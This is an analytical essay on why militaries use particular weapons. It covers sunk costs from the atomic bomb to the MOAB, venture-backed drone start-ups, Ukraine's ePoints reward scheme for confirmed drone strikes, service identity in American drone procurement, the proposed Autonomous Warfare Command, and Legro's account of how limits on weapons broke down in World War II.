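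Leahy is a better witness than Halsey because he saw Truman almost every day, while Halsey had no part in the decision. But Leahy had predicted that the bomb would never go off, which gave him a reason to belittle it afterwards. Both men believed that the naval blockade had already beaten Japan, and after the war the Navy was competing for money with an air force that owed much of its standing to the atomic bomb. They also blamed the wrong people, or at least not the most important ones, since officials were the ones who had to answer to Congress.

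Most historians who have studied the decision to use the atomic bomb think the main reason was to end the war, not to justify the money spent. Richard Frank, in *Downfall* (1999), uses intercepted Japanese messages to argue that Japan's leaders were not close to surrendering on terms the Allies would accept, and that they were rapidly reinforcing Kyushu, where American troops were due to land in November. More than 12,000 Americans had just died taking Okinawa. J. Samuel Walker, in *Prompt and Utter Destruction* (1997), also thinks Truman wanted above all to end the war quickly, and counts justifying the project's cost and impressing the Soviet Union among several lesser reasons. Barton Bernstein stresses that Truman inherited an assumption that the bomb would be used, and that none of his senior advisers saw a good reason to question it. Gar Alperovitz disagrees with all three and thinks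 the main reason was to impress the Soviet Union.

The $2 billion spent on the atomic bomb seems to have been a weak cause of its use. Truman would very probably have used a bomb that cost $20 million, because he still would have had a war to end and a weapon that might end it. And if Japan had surrendered in July, it is hard to imagine anyone bombing a city to satisfy Congress. The money probably mattered more in late 1944, when Germany was out of the race and hardly anyone in authority proposed stopping. Even then, continuing may have been sensible, because the factories already existed and finishing cost little compared with starting. The students' radar-blank plane wasn't worth even the last 10% of its cost because a better plane was already on the market, whereas the bomb had no better rival.

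The officials' fear of Congress also differed somewhat from the students' mistake. If a general expects a hostile inquiry, past spending has future consequences for him, so it is rational for him to want to show results. The country may lose, however, because he has a reason to use the weapon whether or not using it benefits the country.

### Panama, Iraq and Afghanistan

The war with Japan gave Truman such a strong reason to use the atomic bomb that it is hard to detect any other motive. There was much less need for some later weapons when they were first used in war, and critics have accused the US Air Force of showing off its equipment in three of those cases.

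The F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft, was first used in combat during the American invasion of Panama in December 1989. Two F-117s each dropped a 2,000-pound bomb beside a barracks at Río Hato just before US Army Rangers parachuted in. The Pentagon said that the bombs were meant to stun and confuse the Panamanian soldiers without killing them, and that the F-117 could place bombs very precisely at night. But Panama had no air defences that required a stealth aircraft, and other American planes could also bomb accurately in the dark. Critics pointed out that Congress was then arguing over the B-2, a stealth bomber that cost more than $500 million apiece.

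The attack went badly. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney at first praised its accuracy, but months later the Air Force conceded that the pilots had mixed up their aiming points and that a bomb had landed far from where it should have. The Panamanian soldiers were awake and fought back. The attack also showed almost nothing about how the F-117 would perform over Baghdad, which had dense air defences. When F-117s flew there thirteen months after the attack, none was lost. The aircraft was useful there, though government auditors later found that it had hit its targets much less often than the Air Force said.

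The B-1B bomber waited longer to be used in combat. The Air Force bought 100 of them in the 1980s for more than $20 billion, mainly to carry nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. They missed the 1991 Gulf War, partly because of engine trouble and partly because they were still assigned to nuclear duty, and this became an embarrassment. They first saw combat in December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox, four days of American and British strikes on Iraq. The campaign's stated purpose was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. On the second night, two B-1Bs dropped unguided bombs on a Republican Guard barracks at Al Kut.

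The older and cheaper B-52 could have dropped the same bombs, so critics suspected that the Air Force mainly wanted to end the jokes about a bomber that never went to war. The bombs damaged the barracks, and both aircraft returned. If the Air Force did choose the B-1B to improve the aircraft's reputation, it lost little by doing so, and a doubtful motive for first using a weapon doesn't prove that the weapon is bad. The B-1B later proved useful in Afghanistan, where eight of them dropped nearly 40% of the tonnage that coalition air forces delivered in the first six months of the war.

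The third weapon, the GBU-43/B or MOAB, is a bomb of almost ten tonnes that a crew pushes out of the back of a transport plane. Engineers developed it in a hurry for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but no one used it there. On 13 April 2017 American forces dropped one on an Islamic State tunnel network in the Achin district of eastern Afghanistan. General John Nicholson, the American commander, said it was the right weapon for tunnels and mines that were holding up an offensive, and that it spared his troops and their Afghan allies from clearing them on foot. Hamid Karzai, the former Afghan president, accused the United States of using his country as a testing ground for new weapons.

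Afghan officials first said the strike killed 36 militants, then raised the count to more than 90. They reported no civilian deaths. Outsiders could not check these claims because troops kept reporters away from the site. Two weeks later, two American soldiers died fighting the same group in the same district. Sunk cost explains little in this case because each bomb cost about $170,000 to make, no large programme depended on it, and the United States has not publicly acknowledged dropping another. Nicholson's reason fits the target well, but critics of the strike noted that it also served as a message to other governments with tunnels, such as North Korea's.

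The suspicion that the military used an aircraft to protect its funding is strongest for the F-117 in Panama, where the target did not require stealth and the aircraft's makers and the Air Force had a budget to defend. Even there, the evidence is circumstantial, and critics have not produced an order or memo showing that anyone chose the F-117 to help the B-2 win approval in Congress.

### "Combat-proven" and the venture capitalists

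Arms firms also want their weapons used in combat, because they can then advertise them as "combat-proven". The French Rafale fighter entered service in the early 2000s and found no foreign buyer until 2015, after it had fought in Afghanistan, Libya and Mali. Orders for the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone multiplied after Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020. Buyers have good reason to value combat use, because war exposes weapons to mud, jamming, tired crews and an enemy who adapts, and no test range reproduces all of these. But sellers choose which footage to show, and a weapon that has beaten a weak opponent once may earn the same label as one that has survived years against a strong one.

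Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, give defence start-ups a deadline to grow. *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (Schwarz, 2025) explains how this business model works and how it affects the armed forces that buy from the start-ups. A fund normally has to return its investors' money several times over within about ten years. Most of the start-ups it backs fail or disappoint, and about 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns, so the few winners may have to grow fifty- or a hundredfold. Selling a start-up to an established arms company has usually brought much less than a comparable sale in software, so a defence start-up must become large enough to float on the stock market. It also has to raise new money every 12 to 18 months and show growth each time.

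The Pentagon used to take 18 to 24 months to conclude a contract, so a start-up could spend a whole funding round before it had a sale to report. Schwarz argues that investors therefore set out to change how the Pentagon buys. They hired more than 50 former Pentagon officials, lobbied for faster purchasing and sued when the rules favoured older suppliers. They also promoted the view that war with China is close and that software will decide it. Annual American venture investment in defence start-ups rose from $16 billion in 2019 to $33 billion in 2022.

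Schwarz's main concern is that military norms changed along with the purchasing rules. A 2022 Pentagon guidebook on prototypes recommends that developers "fail fast, fail cheap", and the department makes more use of flexible contracts with less oversight. Failing fast is good advice for someone writing a music app, but a weapon that fails may kill a civilian. Schwarz expects the pressure for growth to put inadequate AI products into the field.

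Schwarz has good evidence of the investors' motives and lobbying, but weaker evidence of what they caused. Pentagon officials had complained about slow purchasing for decades before venture capitalists took an interest, and a government worried about China or watching Ukraine would have wanted cheap drones anyway. Schwarz concedes that some defence processes may need an overhaul and that some autonomy may bring an advantage in combat. Berkenstock and Chung (2025) go further in *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, calling full partnership with venture-backed firms "increasingly a strategic necessity" because America's rivals are improving so quickly.

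Schwarz's account also gives a reason to doubt that investors need the weapons they fund to be used at all. A fund profits when a company's valuation rises, and the prospect of a crisis alone can raise it. The fund may have sold its stake before any crisis arrives. The push to use a weapon in combat probably comes more from the start-up, which has to persuade the next customer and the next investor. A video of its drone hitting a tank is about the best evidence it could offer them.

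### Ukraine as a testing ground

Since 2022 Ukraine has been the main place to obtain such a video. Schwarz writes that the war offers start-ups good conditions for testing AI-enabled drones, and that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, finances several drone companies there. The Ukrainian government encourages such testing. In 2025 its defence-technology agency, Brave1, began inviting foreign firms to send weapons for testing at the front and receive reports on how they performed.

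Unlike in the case Karzai complained about, Ukraine's government chose to have new weapons tested in its war. It needs the weapons and has little patience with bad ones. In March 2026 the defence ministry changed how it buys drones, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *Міноборони радикально змінює підхід до закупівель дронів для ЗСУ*. The General Staff now specifies only the technical characteristics it wants, not a product, and a ranking based on combat data determines which drones the state buys. The minister said the system will generate no demand for a drone that doesn't fly or doesn't hit anything. This comes close to removing sunk costs from the decision, because the system takes no account of what anyone has already spent on a design.

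The ministry also tests weapons away from the front. In September 2026 it tested modules that automatically steer a drone onto a moving ground target during the last part of its flight. Modules from six of the seven manufacturers passed and were recommended for purchase, according to Shpodareva (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*.

### Points for confirmed strikes

Part of the combat data comes from a scheme called Army of Drones Bonus, better known as ePoints. A unit films its strike and submits the footage through DELTA, the army's battlefield information system. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), a republished Washington Post report, each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The unit then receives points to spend on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in Brave1's online shop. It receives these in addition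 to its normal supplies.

Ukraine classifies the full list of values, but officials and reporters have disclosed many of them. Brave1's director gave Janes, the defence publisher, the figures for casualties and tanks. The Lowdown Blog (2026), apparently reposting a Telegraph report, adds those for rocket launchers and prisoners. *В пять раз больше мотивации* (Bondarenko, 2026) reports the newest value, from 4 December 2026, when the government raised the reward for shooting down Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

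| Confirmed result | Points |
|---|---|
| Enemy infantryman killed or seriously wounded | 12 |
| Enemy drone pilot killed or seriously wounded | Twice the value of an infantryman |
| Tank immobilised | 20 |
| Tank destroyed | 40 |
| Multiple rocket launcher destroyed | 50 |
| Enemy soldier captured with the help of a drone | 120 |
| Geran-4 or Geran-5 jet drone shot down by small air-defence units | Five times the value of an ordinary Shahed |

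The scheme has grown quickly. By April 2026 about 95% of drone units had joined, and since January they had ordered more than 181,000 items worth 14 billion hryvnias (roughly $320 million), according to the Censor.NET report *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026). By June, orders totaled more than 33 billion hryvnias, according to Delo.ua's *Підрозділи ЗСУ за бойові бали замовили техніки на понад 33 млрд грн*.

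None of the published point values is higher when software, rather than a pilot, chooses the target, but officials encourage automation in less direct ways. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* announces a multiplier for "innovative use of unmanned systems", but doesn't give its size or define "innovative". Aeronaut reports that supply units can earn points by sending autonomous vehicles to the front instead of people, and that Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the scheme, encourages the use of drones partly guided by AI. The ministry also hopes the new reward for stopping jet drones will lead units to adopt fast interceptor drones and autonomous gun turrets. The need is clear in that case, since at first only aircraft could stop the jet drones.

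Fedorov is sure that the points change behaviour. The points for killing an infantryman rose from two to six in 2025, and Euromaidan Press reports that he told *Politico* this doubled the number killed in a month. That September the government doubled the points to 12. Ukraine counted 18,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones that month, twice as many as in October 2024.

The points may well have helped, but other things changed too. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, a copy of a Guardian report, says the number of units in the competition rose from 95 in August 2025 to 400 that autumn, so more strikes probably entered the count. Russia had also pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of infantry forward on foot. Brave1's director told The Washington Post that this was why the government raised the reward for infantry. With more soldiers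 in the open, drone crews would have hit more of them whatever the reward.

The scheme gives drone units a material interest in using drones. Fedorov, quoted by The Independent, said, "The more infantry you kill, the more drones you get to kill more infantry." At first only drone strikes counted, so a unit that stopped an attack with rifles earned nothing. The ministry has since added reconnaissance, ground robots, snipers, helicopters and the mobile teams that shoot at Shaheds. This reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because points still depend on what a camera can confirm. A unit that holds a trench for a month, or frightens an enemy into staying put, has little to film. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst, told The Washington Post that killing infantry will not be enough to win the war, and that strikes deeper behind the front matter more.

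Restraint is even harder to film, and the official descriptions of the scheme mention no points for holding fire when a target is doubtful and no deduction for hitting the wrong person. The Washington Post describes a video submitted for points in April 2026, in which a Russian soldier notices the drone just before it reaches him, throws his hands above his head and begins to run. A second video shows his body. The strike counted as a confirmed kill, probably worth 12 points. The soldier may have been panicking rather than surrendering, and the Post could not independently verify the footage.

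The 120 points for a prisoner, by contrast, give a crew a strong reason to accept a surrender when it recognises one, although taking a prisoner is slower and riskier than killing him. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*, on a government website, confirms that a capture earns ten times as many points as a kill. The compulsory videos could also help investigators, who in most wars have no film of the moment of attack.

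Censor.NET reports that Ukraine and its partners also use the videos of confirmed strikes to train AI models. A crew that films a hit to earn its next drone therefore supplies examples that can teach software to find targets, whether or not its members want software to do that job.

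## Why each military service favours some machines and neglects others

Arms firms and drone crews can gain from the use of almost any weapon that works, but armies, navies and air forces are more selective. Each service has an idea of its central task, known as its service identity. Senior officers tend to want machines that serve that task and to neglect others, even useful ones.

Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had been a Pentagon official in the 1960s, gave the classic account in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that every organisation has an "essence", its dominant group's view of what work it should do and what equipment it needs. Officials fight for money and missions that strengthen this essence. They care much less about other missions, and may accept one mainly to keep it from a rival.

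Bomber pilots ran the US Air Force in the early 1950s, and they thought its essential job was flying nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union. Ballistic missiles offered a way to do this without pilots, but Air Force leaders gave them little money until civilian officials insisted in 1954. General Bernard Schriever then developed the missiles in a separate office. Meanwhile, the Air Force fought hard to stop the Army from getting its own long-range missiles, because Air Force leaders did not want another service to have the mission.

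### Budgets, promotions and doctrine

American services decide most of what goes into their own budgets, so officers' preferences quickly affect which machines get built. In *How to Lose the Robotics Revolution*, Scharre (2014) reported that only one in 20 dollars for developing and buying equipment went to unmanned systems, although Pentagon planning documents were full of praise for them. Scharre had worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous systems and wanted more robots. He found that the services readily used them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, but rarely for work that officers considered their own, such as air combat or ground assault. The Army even prohibited using unmanned vehicles to evacuate casualties.

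Promotions pass the same preferences on to the next generation of officers. By 2014 every chief of the Air Force had been a pilot, and all but two had flown fighters or bombers. That year government auditors found that the service's drone pilots had done worse than the average officer in 20 of 24 promotion rounds since 2006. This may be partly because commanders had often sent their less promising pilots to fly drones, which itself shows that they valued the job less. In 2013 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta created a medal for drone operators and others who affected a battle from far away, and ranked it above the Bronze Star. Veterans' groups objected so strongly that his successor cancelled it two months later.

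Doctrine, the official guidance on how to fight, can lead two services to use nearly identical machines quite differently. Scharre compares the Air Force's Predator with the Army's Gray Eagle, two drones that a layman could hardly tell apart.

| | Air Force Predator | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Who flew it | Officers in flight suits | Enlisted soldiers |
| How they flew it | With a joystick, in a mock cockpit | From a console, by telling it where to go; take-off and landing were automatic |
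| Where they sat | Mostly in the United States | In the theatre of war |
| Aircraft per operator | One, with little interest in more | One, with two planned from 2015 |

These habits led both services to use their drone operators inefficiently. The Army sent its operators abroad in rotation, so it needed about two more at home for each one deployed. An internal study in 2011 confirmed that the operators at home could have flown extra missions remotely at very little cost, but the Army did not let them. It expected soldiers to deploy to war, and its leaders also feared that the Air Force would take over their drones if they copied its methods. The Air Force did little to let one pilot control several aircraft. Defense Secretary Robert Gates directed nearly $50 million to this in 2010, but Scharre writes that the Air Force failed to comply. Its officials privately described the technology as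 an investment for the "decade after next".

American commanders were badly short of aerial surveillance in those years, so a lack of military need cannot easily explain either refusal. The Air Force had a practical objection, since operators in early trials had struggled with clumsy controls and too many tasks, but it chose not to pay for better controls.

Air Force officers preferred one pilot per aircraft because it protected the status of pilots, but it also protected some human control, which nobody seems to have planned. A crew that watches one drone can give a possible strike its full attention, while operators with ten drones each have to divide their attention among them.

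### The argument of The Hand Behind Unmanned

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald apply the idea of service identity to the whole American arsenal of unmanned weapons, from mines and torpedoes to missiles and drones. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, the podcast that accompanies their 2025 book of the same name, they trace their interest to a visit to a Marine base during the war on terror. The Marines explained why they distrusted unmanned aircraft when bombs had to fall close to their own troops, but one of them then said that, whether they liked it or not, "unmanned is inevitable". Schneider and Macdonald disagreed, because somebody had chosen to buy each of those aircraft.

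The United States was poorly equipped for the kind of war that Ukraine has fought since 2022. The Air Force had hundreds of Reapers, the Predator's larger successor, which cost around $30 million each and need bases and fairly safe skies. Ukraine needed small drones that cost a few hundred dollars, and enough of them to lose thousands a month. The American services had very few drones of this kind.

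Better technology does not explain that choice. Radios and computers made remotely flown aircraft possible, along with long-range missiles and smart mines, yet the United States invested much less in mines. Technology also does not explain why the service run by pilots bought the most pilotless aircraft. Wealth does not explain much either, because a rich country still has to decide what to buy.

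Schneider and Macdonald's own explanation starts with two beliefs. One is that military technology advances in revolutions and that whoever moves first wins. Its main source was Andrew Marshall, who for more than forty years ran the Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office for long-term thinking. In the 1980s the office translated Soviet research on automation, from which Marshall drew a vision of sensors and precision missiles that could find and destroy a major power's forces at long range. He also cultivated junior officers and civilians who later held senior posts, according to Rhodes's review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned*.

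The other belief is that the American public will not put up with casualties. Officers who had lived through Vietnam, such as Colin Powell, brought it into military planning and education, and it made any machine that kept Americans out of danger attractive. Schneider, who served in the Air Force, learned it in her own military education. But at the book's launch, reported by the Hoover Institution, she said that Americans mind casualties when they expect to lose a war or don't believe in it, and that the evidence for a general aversion is unclear.

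A belief affects what the Pentagon buys only if people champion it and have an opportunity to act, usually a war or another shock that loosens the budget. Each service then accepts the belief in whatever form suits its identity. Schneider's example is the Air Force, which adopted unmanned aircraft more readily than the other services did, but in ways that supported its core idea of strategic air power.

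After the attacks of September 2001, the United States fought enemies with almost no air defences. This gave the military a chance to act on the belief about casualties, and the Air Force met the demand with aircraft that could circle for most of a day while their pilots sat safely in Nevada. The missiles, mines and robust communications that Marshall's followers had wanted for a war against a major power got less support. Cheap disposable drones probably got the least, because they offered neither a technological revolution nor a respectable career.

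The US Navy had already neglected some unmanned weapons in this way. German and Austro-Hungarian submarines armed with torpedoes sank almost 5,000 merchant ships in the First World War. But when the Navy's budget fell after the war, it ranked torpedoes and mines below aircraft, submarines and carriers. It entered the Second World War with a small stock of unreliable torpedoes, although its new submarines depended on them.

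Reviewers of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* admire its research but are less sure about its explanation of the causes. Hutto finds the causal process ambiguous. He writes that Schneider and Macdonald credit the champions, but in their own narrative a champion fails if the technology does not fit the current war. If the war determines which champion succeeds, the beliefs may matter less than Schneider and Macdonald think. Rhodes wanted more on what commanders needed. The Predator was not especially advanced, but commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted it because it could watch a place for far longer than a crewed aircraft could.

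Another reviewer complained that the book barely covers the CIA, which did more than any armed service to advance the Predator in its early years. In 1994 the agency flew the Predator's forerunner, the Gnat 750, over Bosnia. In 2000 it sponsored Predator flights over Afghanistan to look for Osama bin Laden. They filmed a man who was probably bin Laden, which strengthened the case for arming the drone. The omission is odd because the CIA's record may well support the book's theory. The agency adopted drones early, and it had no corps of fighter pilots whose status they could threaten. But it also needed drones urgently, and the book does not separate these two reasons.

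The lack of cheap drones in 2022 may also have been less of a mistake than it looks. Small attack drones became good and cheap only in the late 2010s. Ukraine turned to them partly because it was short of shells and aircraft, while the United States expected to have plenty of aircraft. Service identity better explains the years since, when every service could watch the war in Ukraine and still bought small drones slowly.

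### The Predator, the Reaper and the X-47B

The Air Force's acceptance of the Predator seems the opposite of the Navy's treatment of its own combat drone. The Predator began as a joint experiment in 1994 and flew over Bosnia the next year. The Army also wanted it, but Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, lobbied for it, and in 1996 the defense secretary gave it to the Air Force. Hutto argues that the Air Force seeks such missions because it is a young service, anxious about its independence, and takes on work that might otherwise go elsewhere. Halperin had observed the same motive in the fight over missiles forty years earlier.

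The Air Force acquired the Predator but did not make it a priority. In 2000 General John Jumper, who led the service's combat command, had it armed with Hellfire missiles, and it first fired them in war over Afghanistan in October 2001. Ground commanders then asked for far more drones than the Air Force supplied. Gates complained in a speech in April 2008 that getting more surveillance aircraft into the wars was "like pulling teeth". Two months later he removed the Air Force's civilian head and its chief of staff. The official reason was the careless handling of nuclear weapons, but they had also clashed with him over drones. The Air Force kept about five times as many Predators and Reapers in the air around the clock in 2014 as in 2006, but by then it was already cutting the fleet.

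The Air Force's leaders could accept the Predator and Reaper because these drones did not take over the work of fighter pilots. Neither could survive against modern air defences or shoot down an enemy fighter. The Air Force also insisted on calling them "remotely piloted aircraft", so the people who flew them still counted as pilots.

The Navy's X-47B was more ambitious. Northrop Grumman built two of these tailless, stealthy jets to test whether a drone could operate from an aircraft carrier. The X-47B had bomb bays but never carried weapons. Software flew it, and an operator gave it instructions with a keyboard and mouse. In 2013 it took off from the carrier *George H.W. Bush* and later landed on it. Landing on a carrier is among the hardest things naval pilots do. In 2015 the X-47B became the first unmanned aircraft to refuel in the air, after which the Navy stopped flying it.

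Supporters had hoped the next step would be a stealthy drone that could bomb well-defended targets far from the carrier. The Navy instead planned one that would mostly watch undefended areas and carry a few bombs. Senator John McCain and Representative Randy Forbes objected that this wasted the opportunity. Chinese missiles were forcing carriers to stay further from the coast, and the Navy's fighters could not fly far enough to make up for the added distance. In February 2016 the Pentagon dropped the strike mission altogether and turned the project into an unmanned tanker, which became Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray.

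The Navy's choice of a tanker drone over a strike drone suited its strike pilots. A strike drone would have competed with crewed fighters for money and for space on a crowded deck, whereas a tanker increases the range of those fighters and spares their pilots a tedious job. But there were also good military reasons to choose the tanker. Navy fighters were spending between a fifth and a third of their flights refuelling other fighters, which wore them out. A tanker was cheaper too, and a simpler way to learn how to operate drones from a carrier. The Navy's pilots also didn't make all the decisions. The Pentagon's joint requirements board, which included senior officers from every service, had already reduced the planned strike role in 2012 to hold down the cost. The Navy's civilian head, Ray Mabus, was enthusiastic about drones and said in 2015 that the F-35 would almost certainly be the Navy's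 last crewed strike fighter.

The services' needs also differed. The Air Force was fighting two wars in which it needed the Predator, under a defense secretary who kept demanding more of them, while the Navy had no war that required a stealthy strike drone. Need would therefore predict much the same result as identity. But identity also explains why both services accepted drones for watching, waiting or carrying fuel, and kept the fight against a capable enemy for crewed aircraft.

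That preference can change. In 2014 Scharre thought that using combat drones to accompany crewed fighters was still more than many in the Air Force would accept. In 2025 the service began flying prototypes of such drones, and it gave them designations beginning "FQ", for unmanned fighter. The drones are subordinate to a human pilot, so fighter pilots can accept them more easily than they could accept giving up the cockpit.

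### Autonomous Warfare Command

A machine that no service considers essential needs powerful outsiders to push for it, as Gates did for drones. Another way to support a neglected machine is to create an organisation dedicated mainly to it. Congress did something similar for special forces, which the services had treated as a sideline for years. In 1986 it ordered the creation of Special Operations Command and gave it its own budget.

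The Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) that Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 would be the equivalent for unmanned weapons. It would join the 11 combatant commands, which direct American forces in a region or for a particular task. The services normally recruit, train and equip those forces, but *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities" so that it could also develop and buy weapons.

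The main reason he gave is that war is changing faster than the Pentagon's process for buying weapons. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, in which soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs learn from each other quickly, rather than a winning drone. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that he also wants a "high-low mix" of expensive weapons and masses of cheap ones. Both are reasonable answers to the problem that Schneider and Macdonald describe, and neither requires a weapon to choose its own targets.

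Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed unmanned systems for special forces. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which a smaller English army beat the French. He says the longbow, a new technology, defeated expensive old armour, and that cheap drones can do the same to today's weapons.

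The story illustrates the belief in military revolutions, but it is poor history. English archers had already beaten a French army with the longbow at Crécy in 1346, so the weapon was not new at Agincourt. Deep mud and a narrow field also contributed much to the French defeat there. France went on to win the war, as Vincent (2026) points out in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Senate committee expressed the belief in military revolutions more plainly in June, when it proposed a similar command to encourage the Pentagon "to adopt the future of warfare", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Its wording sounds much like the view of the Marine who thought unmanned weapons were inevitable.

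The people who spread such beliefs have changed too. Marshall had strong opinions about which weapons would matter, but he did not sell weapons. The Pentagon closed the Office of Net Assessment in 2025, and at the book's launch Schneider worried about what would guide decisions on weapons in its place. Hegseth announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare, in the same speech as AutoWarCom. The project's directors are Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, a founder of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

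On 30 November West and Strasiser sent the services and commands a one-page memo with four deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: instruct the services on career fields for robotics;
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's special powers;
- 7 January 2027: send the president a nominee for the four-star commander;
- 1 October 2027: have the command ready to begin work.

The new career fields may outlast the rest of the plan. The services are to create job specialties for what Hegseth calls "a new generation of autonomous warfighters", so that officers can work with drones without leaving the main path to promotion, as the Air Force's drone pilots had to.

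Hegseth can do some of this without Congress. The president can create a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review, but the Senate must confirm the commander. Giving the command budget and purchasing powers like those of Special Operations Command may require a new law. The Senate committee's version of the defense bill would grant some of these powers, but with more limited purchasing power than Hegseth wants. The House bill has no such provision. By early December, support for including the command in the final bill looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. As a fallback, West and Strasiser propose that the defense secretary delegate powers he already has.

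The funding is just as uncertain. For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing organisation that manages drone development, up from $226 million in 2026 (The National, *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones*, 2026). Much of the drone money it requested was in a separate $350 billion package that Congress was meant to pass on a party-line vote (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The Democrats won both chambers in November, and in early December the White House budget director acknowledged that passing the package this way was probably no longer possible (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*).

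### What the command could do to human control

The word "autonomous" in the command's name covers many drones that people fly by remote control. The plans announced so far concern purchasing, careers and authority, and do not change Directive 3000.09. Any claim about how the command will affect human control is therefore an inference, mostly from how earlier military organisations have behaved.

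If Halperin is right, officers in the new command will come to see autonomy as the command's essence and will defend it in arguments over money and rules. The older services often kept a person in charge of a machine because their officers' job was to fly aircraft or command ships and tanks. The new command's officers could still want a person to choose each target for legal, moral or practical reasons, but they would not need one to protect their own jobs.

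The command would also buy weapons and plan how to use them. Hegseth presents this as a way to get ideas to the battlefield faster. Usually a combatant command says what it needs and a service decides what to build, so officers in both can ask whether a weapon needs as much autonomy as its makers propose. If one organisation did both jobs, fewer people outside the programme would ask. The senior reviewers under the directive would remain outside the programme, but a four-star officer could cite urgent need and ask them for a waiver.

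An organisation devoted to one technology might also be more careful with it. The US Navy gave its nuclear reactors to a single-minded organisation under Admiral Hyman Rickover, who loved the technology and enforced its safety rules more harshly than anyone else. The Navy has operated reactors since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Officers who spend their careers on autonomous weapons should understand better than most how these weapons fail, and they have reason to be careful because a well-publicised massacre of civilians could destroy their command. But Rickover personally controlled the training and approval of reactor operators for three decades, and he was willing to make people wait. The purpose of Project Agincourt is speed, and its leaders have a year to complete it.

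The services may also weaken the plan before it has any effect. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service will set up its own component of the command, and National Law Review expects most of the purchasing money to stay with the services. The Army has moved fastest. The day after Hegseth's speech, its acting secretary ordered autonomous units in branches including armour, aviation and artillery, and wanted "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles in the field by the 2028 fiscal year. These are close to the core tasks that Scharre found the Army reserving for soldiers in 2014, although an autonomous launcher may only drive itself and still need a person to choose the target.

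But the Army had recently told a unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare to become an ordinary infantry battalion again. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* reports that members of Congress from both parties have asked the Army to explain why.

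## How military culture broke or kept limits on weapons

The beliefs that lead a service to buy one machine and neglect another may also affect whether it respects limits on how to fight. Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, looked for this effect in Britain and Germany. Between the wars, governments had condemned three methods as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of poison gas. Britain and Germany entered the war in September 1939 hoping to avoid all three, although each method had recognised military value. The limit on submarines collapsed within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, but neither country used gas against the other.

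### How officers read an accident

Legro argues that organisational culture explains why some accidents lead to escalation, the crossing of an agreed limit, while others have no consequences. Organisational culture is the shared beliefs in a military body about how wars should be fought. In peacetime these beliefs guide what a service buys, plans and rehearses, so they make some accidents more likely than others. They also matter after an accident, when officers have to explain it to their government.

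If the enemy breaks a limit, perhaps by mistake, officers whose service's culture suits the forbidden method tend to treat the incident as deliberate, publicise it and stress the advantages of replying in kind. Where the method doesn't suit the culture, officers tend to accept that the incident was a mistake, keep it quiet and turn down chances to use it as propaganda. Governments depend on these officers in wartime, because few outsiders understand military operations and there is little time to prepare new plans.

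Legro compared this theory with three older ones. The first is Carl von Clausewitz's idea of "friction", the chance and confusion of battle, which makes unintended escalation likely when fighting is intense, complex and uncertain. The second is the security dilemma, in which each side fears that the other will strike first, so escalation is likely when striking first brings a large advantage. The third, traditional organisation theory, holds that all armed forces want freedom to attack and will therefore push past a limit wherever they have routines for using the weapon. Legro disagreed most with the third, because he thought officers could also uphold a limit.

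### The *Athenia* and the *Bremen*

Under treaties of 1930 and 1936, a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler ordered his U-boats to obey these rules because he hoped to avoid a long war with Britain and remembered that submarine attacks on merchant ships had helped bring the United States into the First World War. On the evening of 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat commanded by a young captain named Lemp torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* north-west of Ireland, killing 112 people.

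Lemp said that he had mistaken the liner *Athenia* for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the ship was neither zigzagging nor unlit. The evening was clear, and Lemp came within 800 yards, close enough to see the lifeboats and the absence of guns. Other accounts say the ship was already blacked out for war, which would make the mistake easier to understand. There is no sign that Lemp thought the ship had detected him, so he could have waited.

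Legro blames Lemp's training. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, had taught his captains to attack enemy trade and never to miss an opportunity. The captains were not in the habit of telling one kind of ship from another, and their superiors had to explain the treaty rules to them on the eve of war. When news of the sinking reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy refused to believe that a U-boat was responsible, but Dönitz thought it quite possible.

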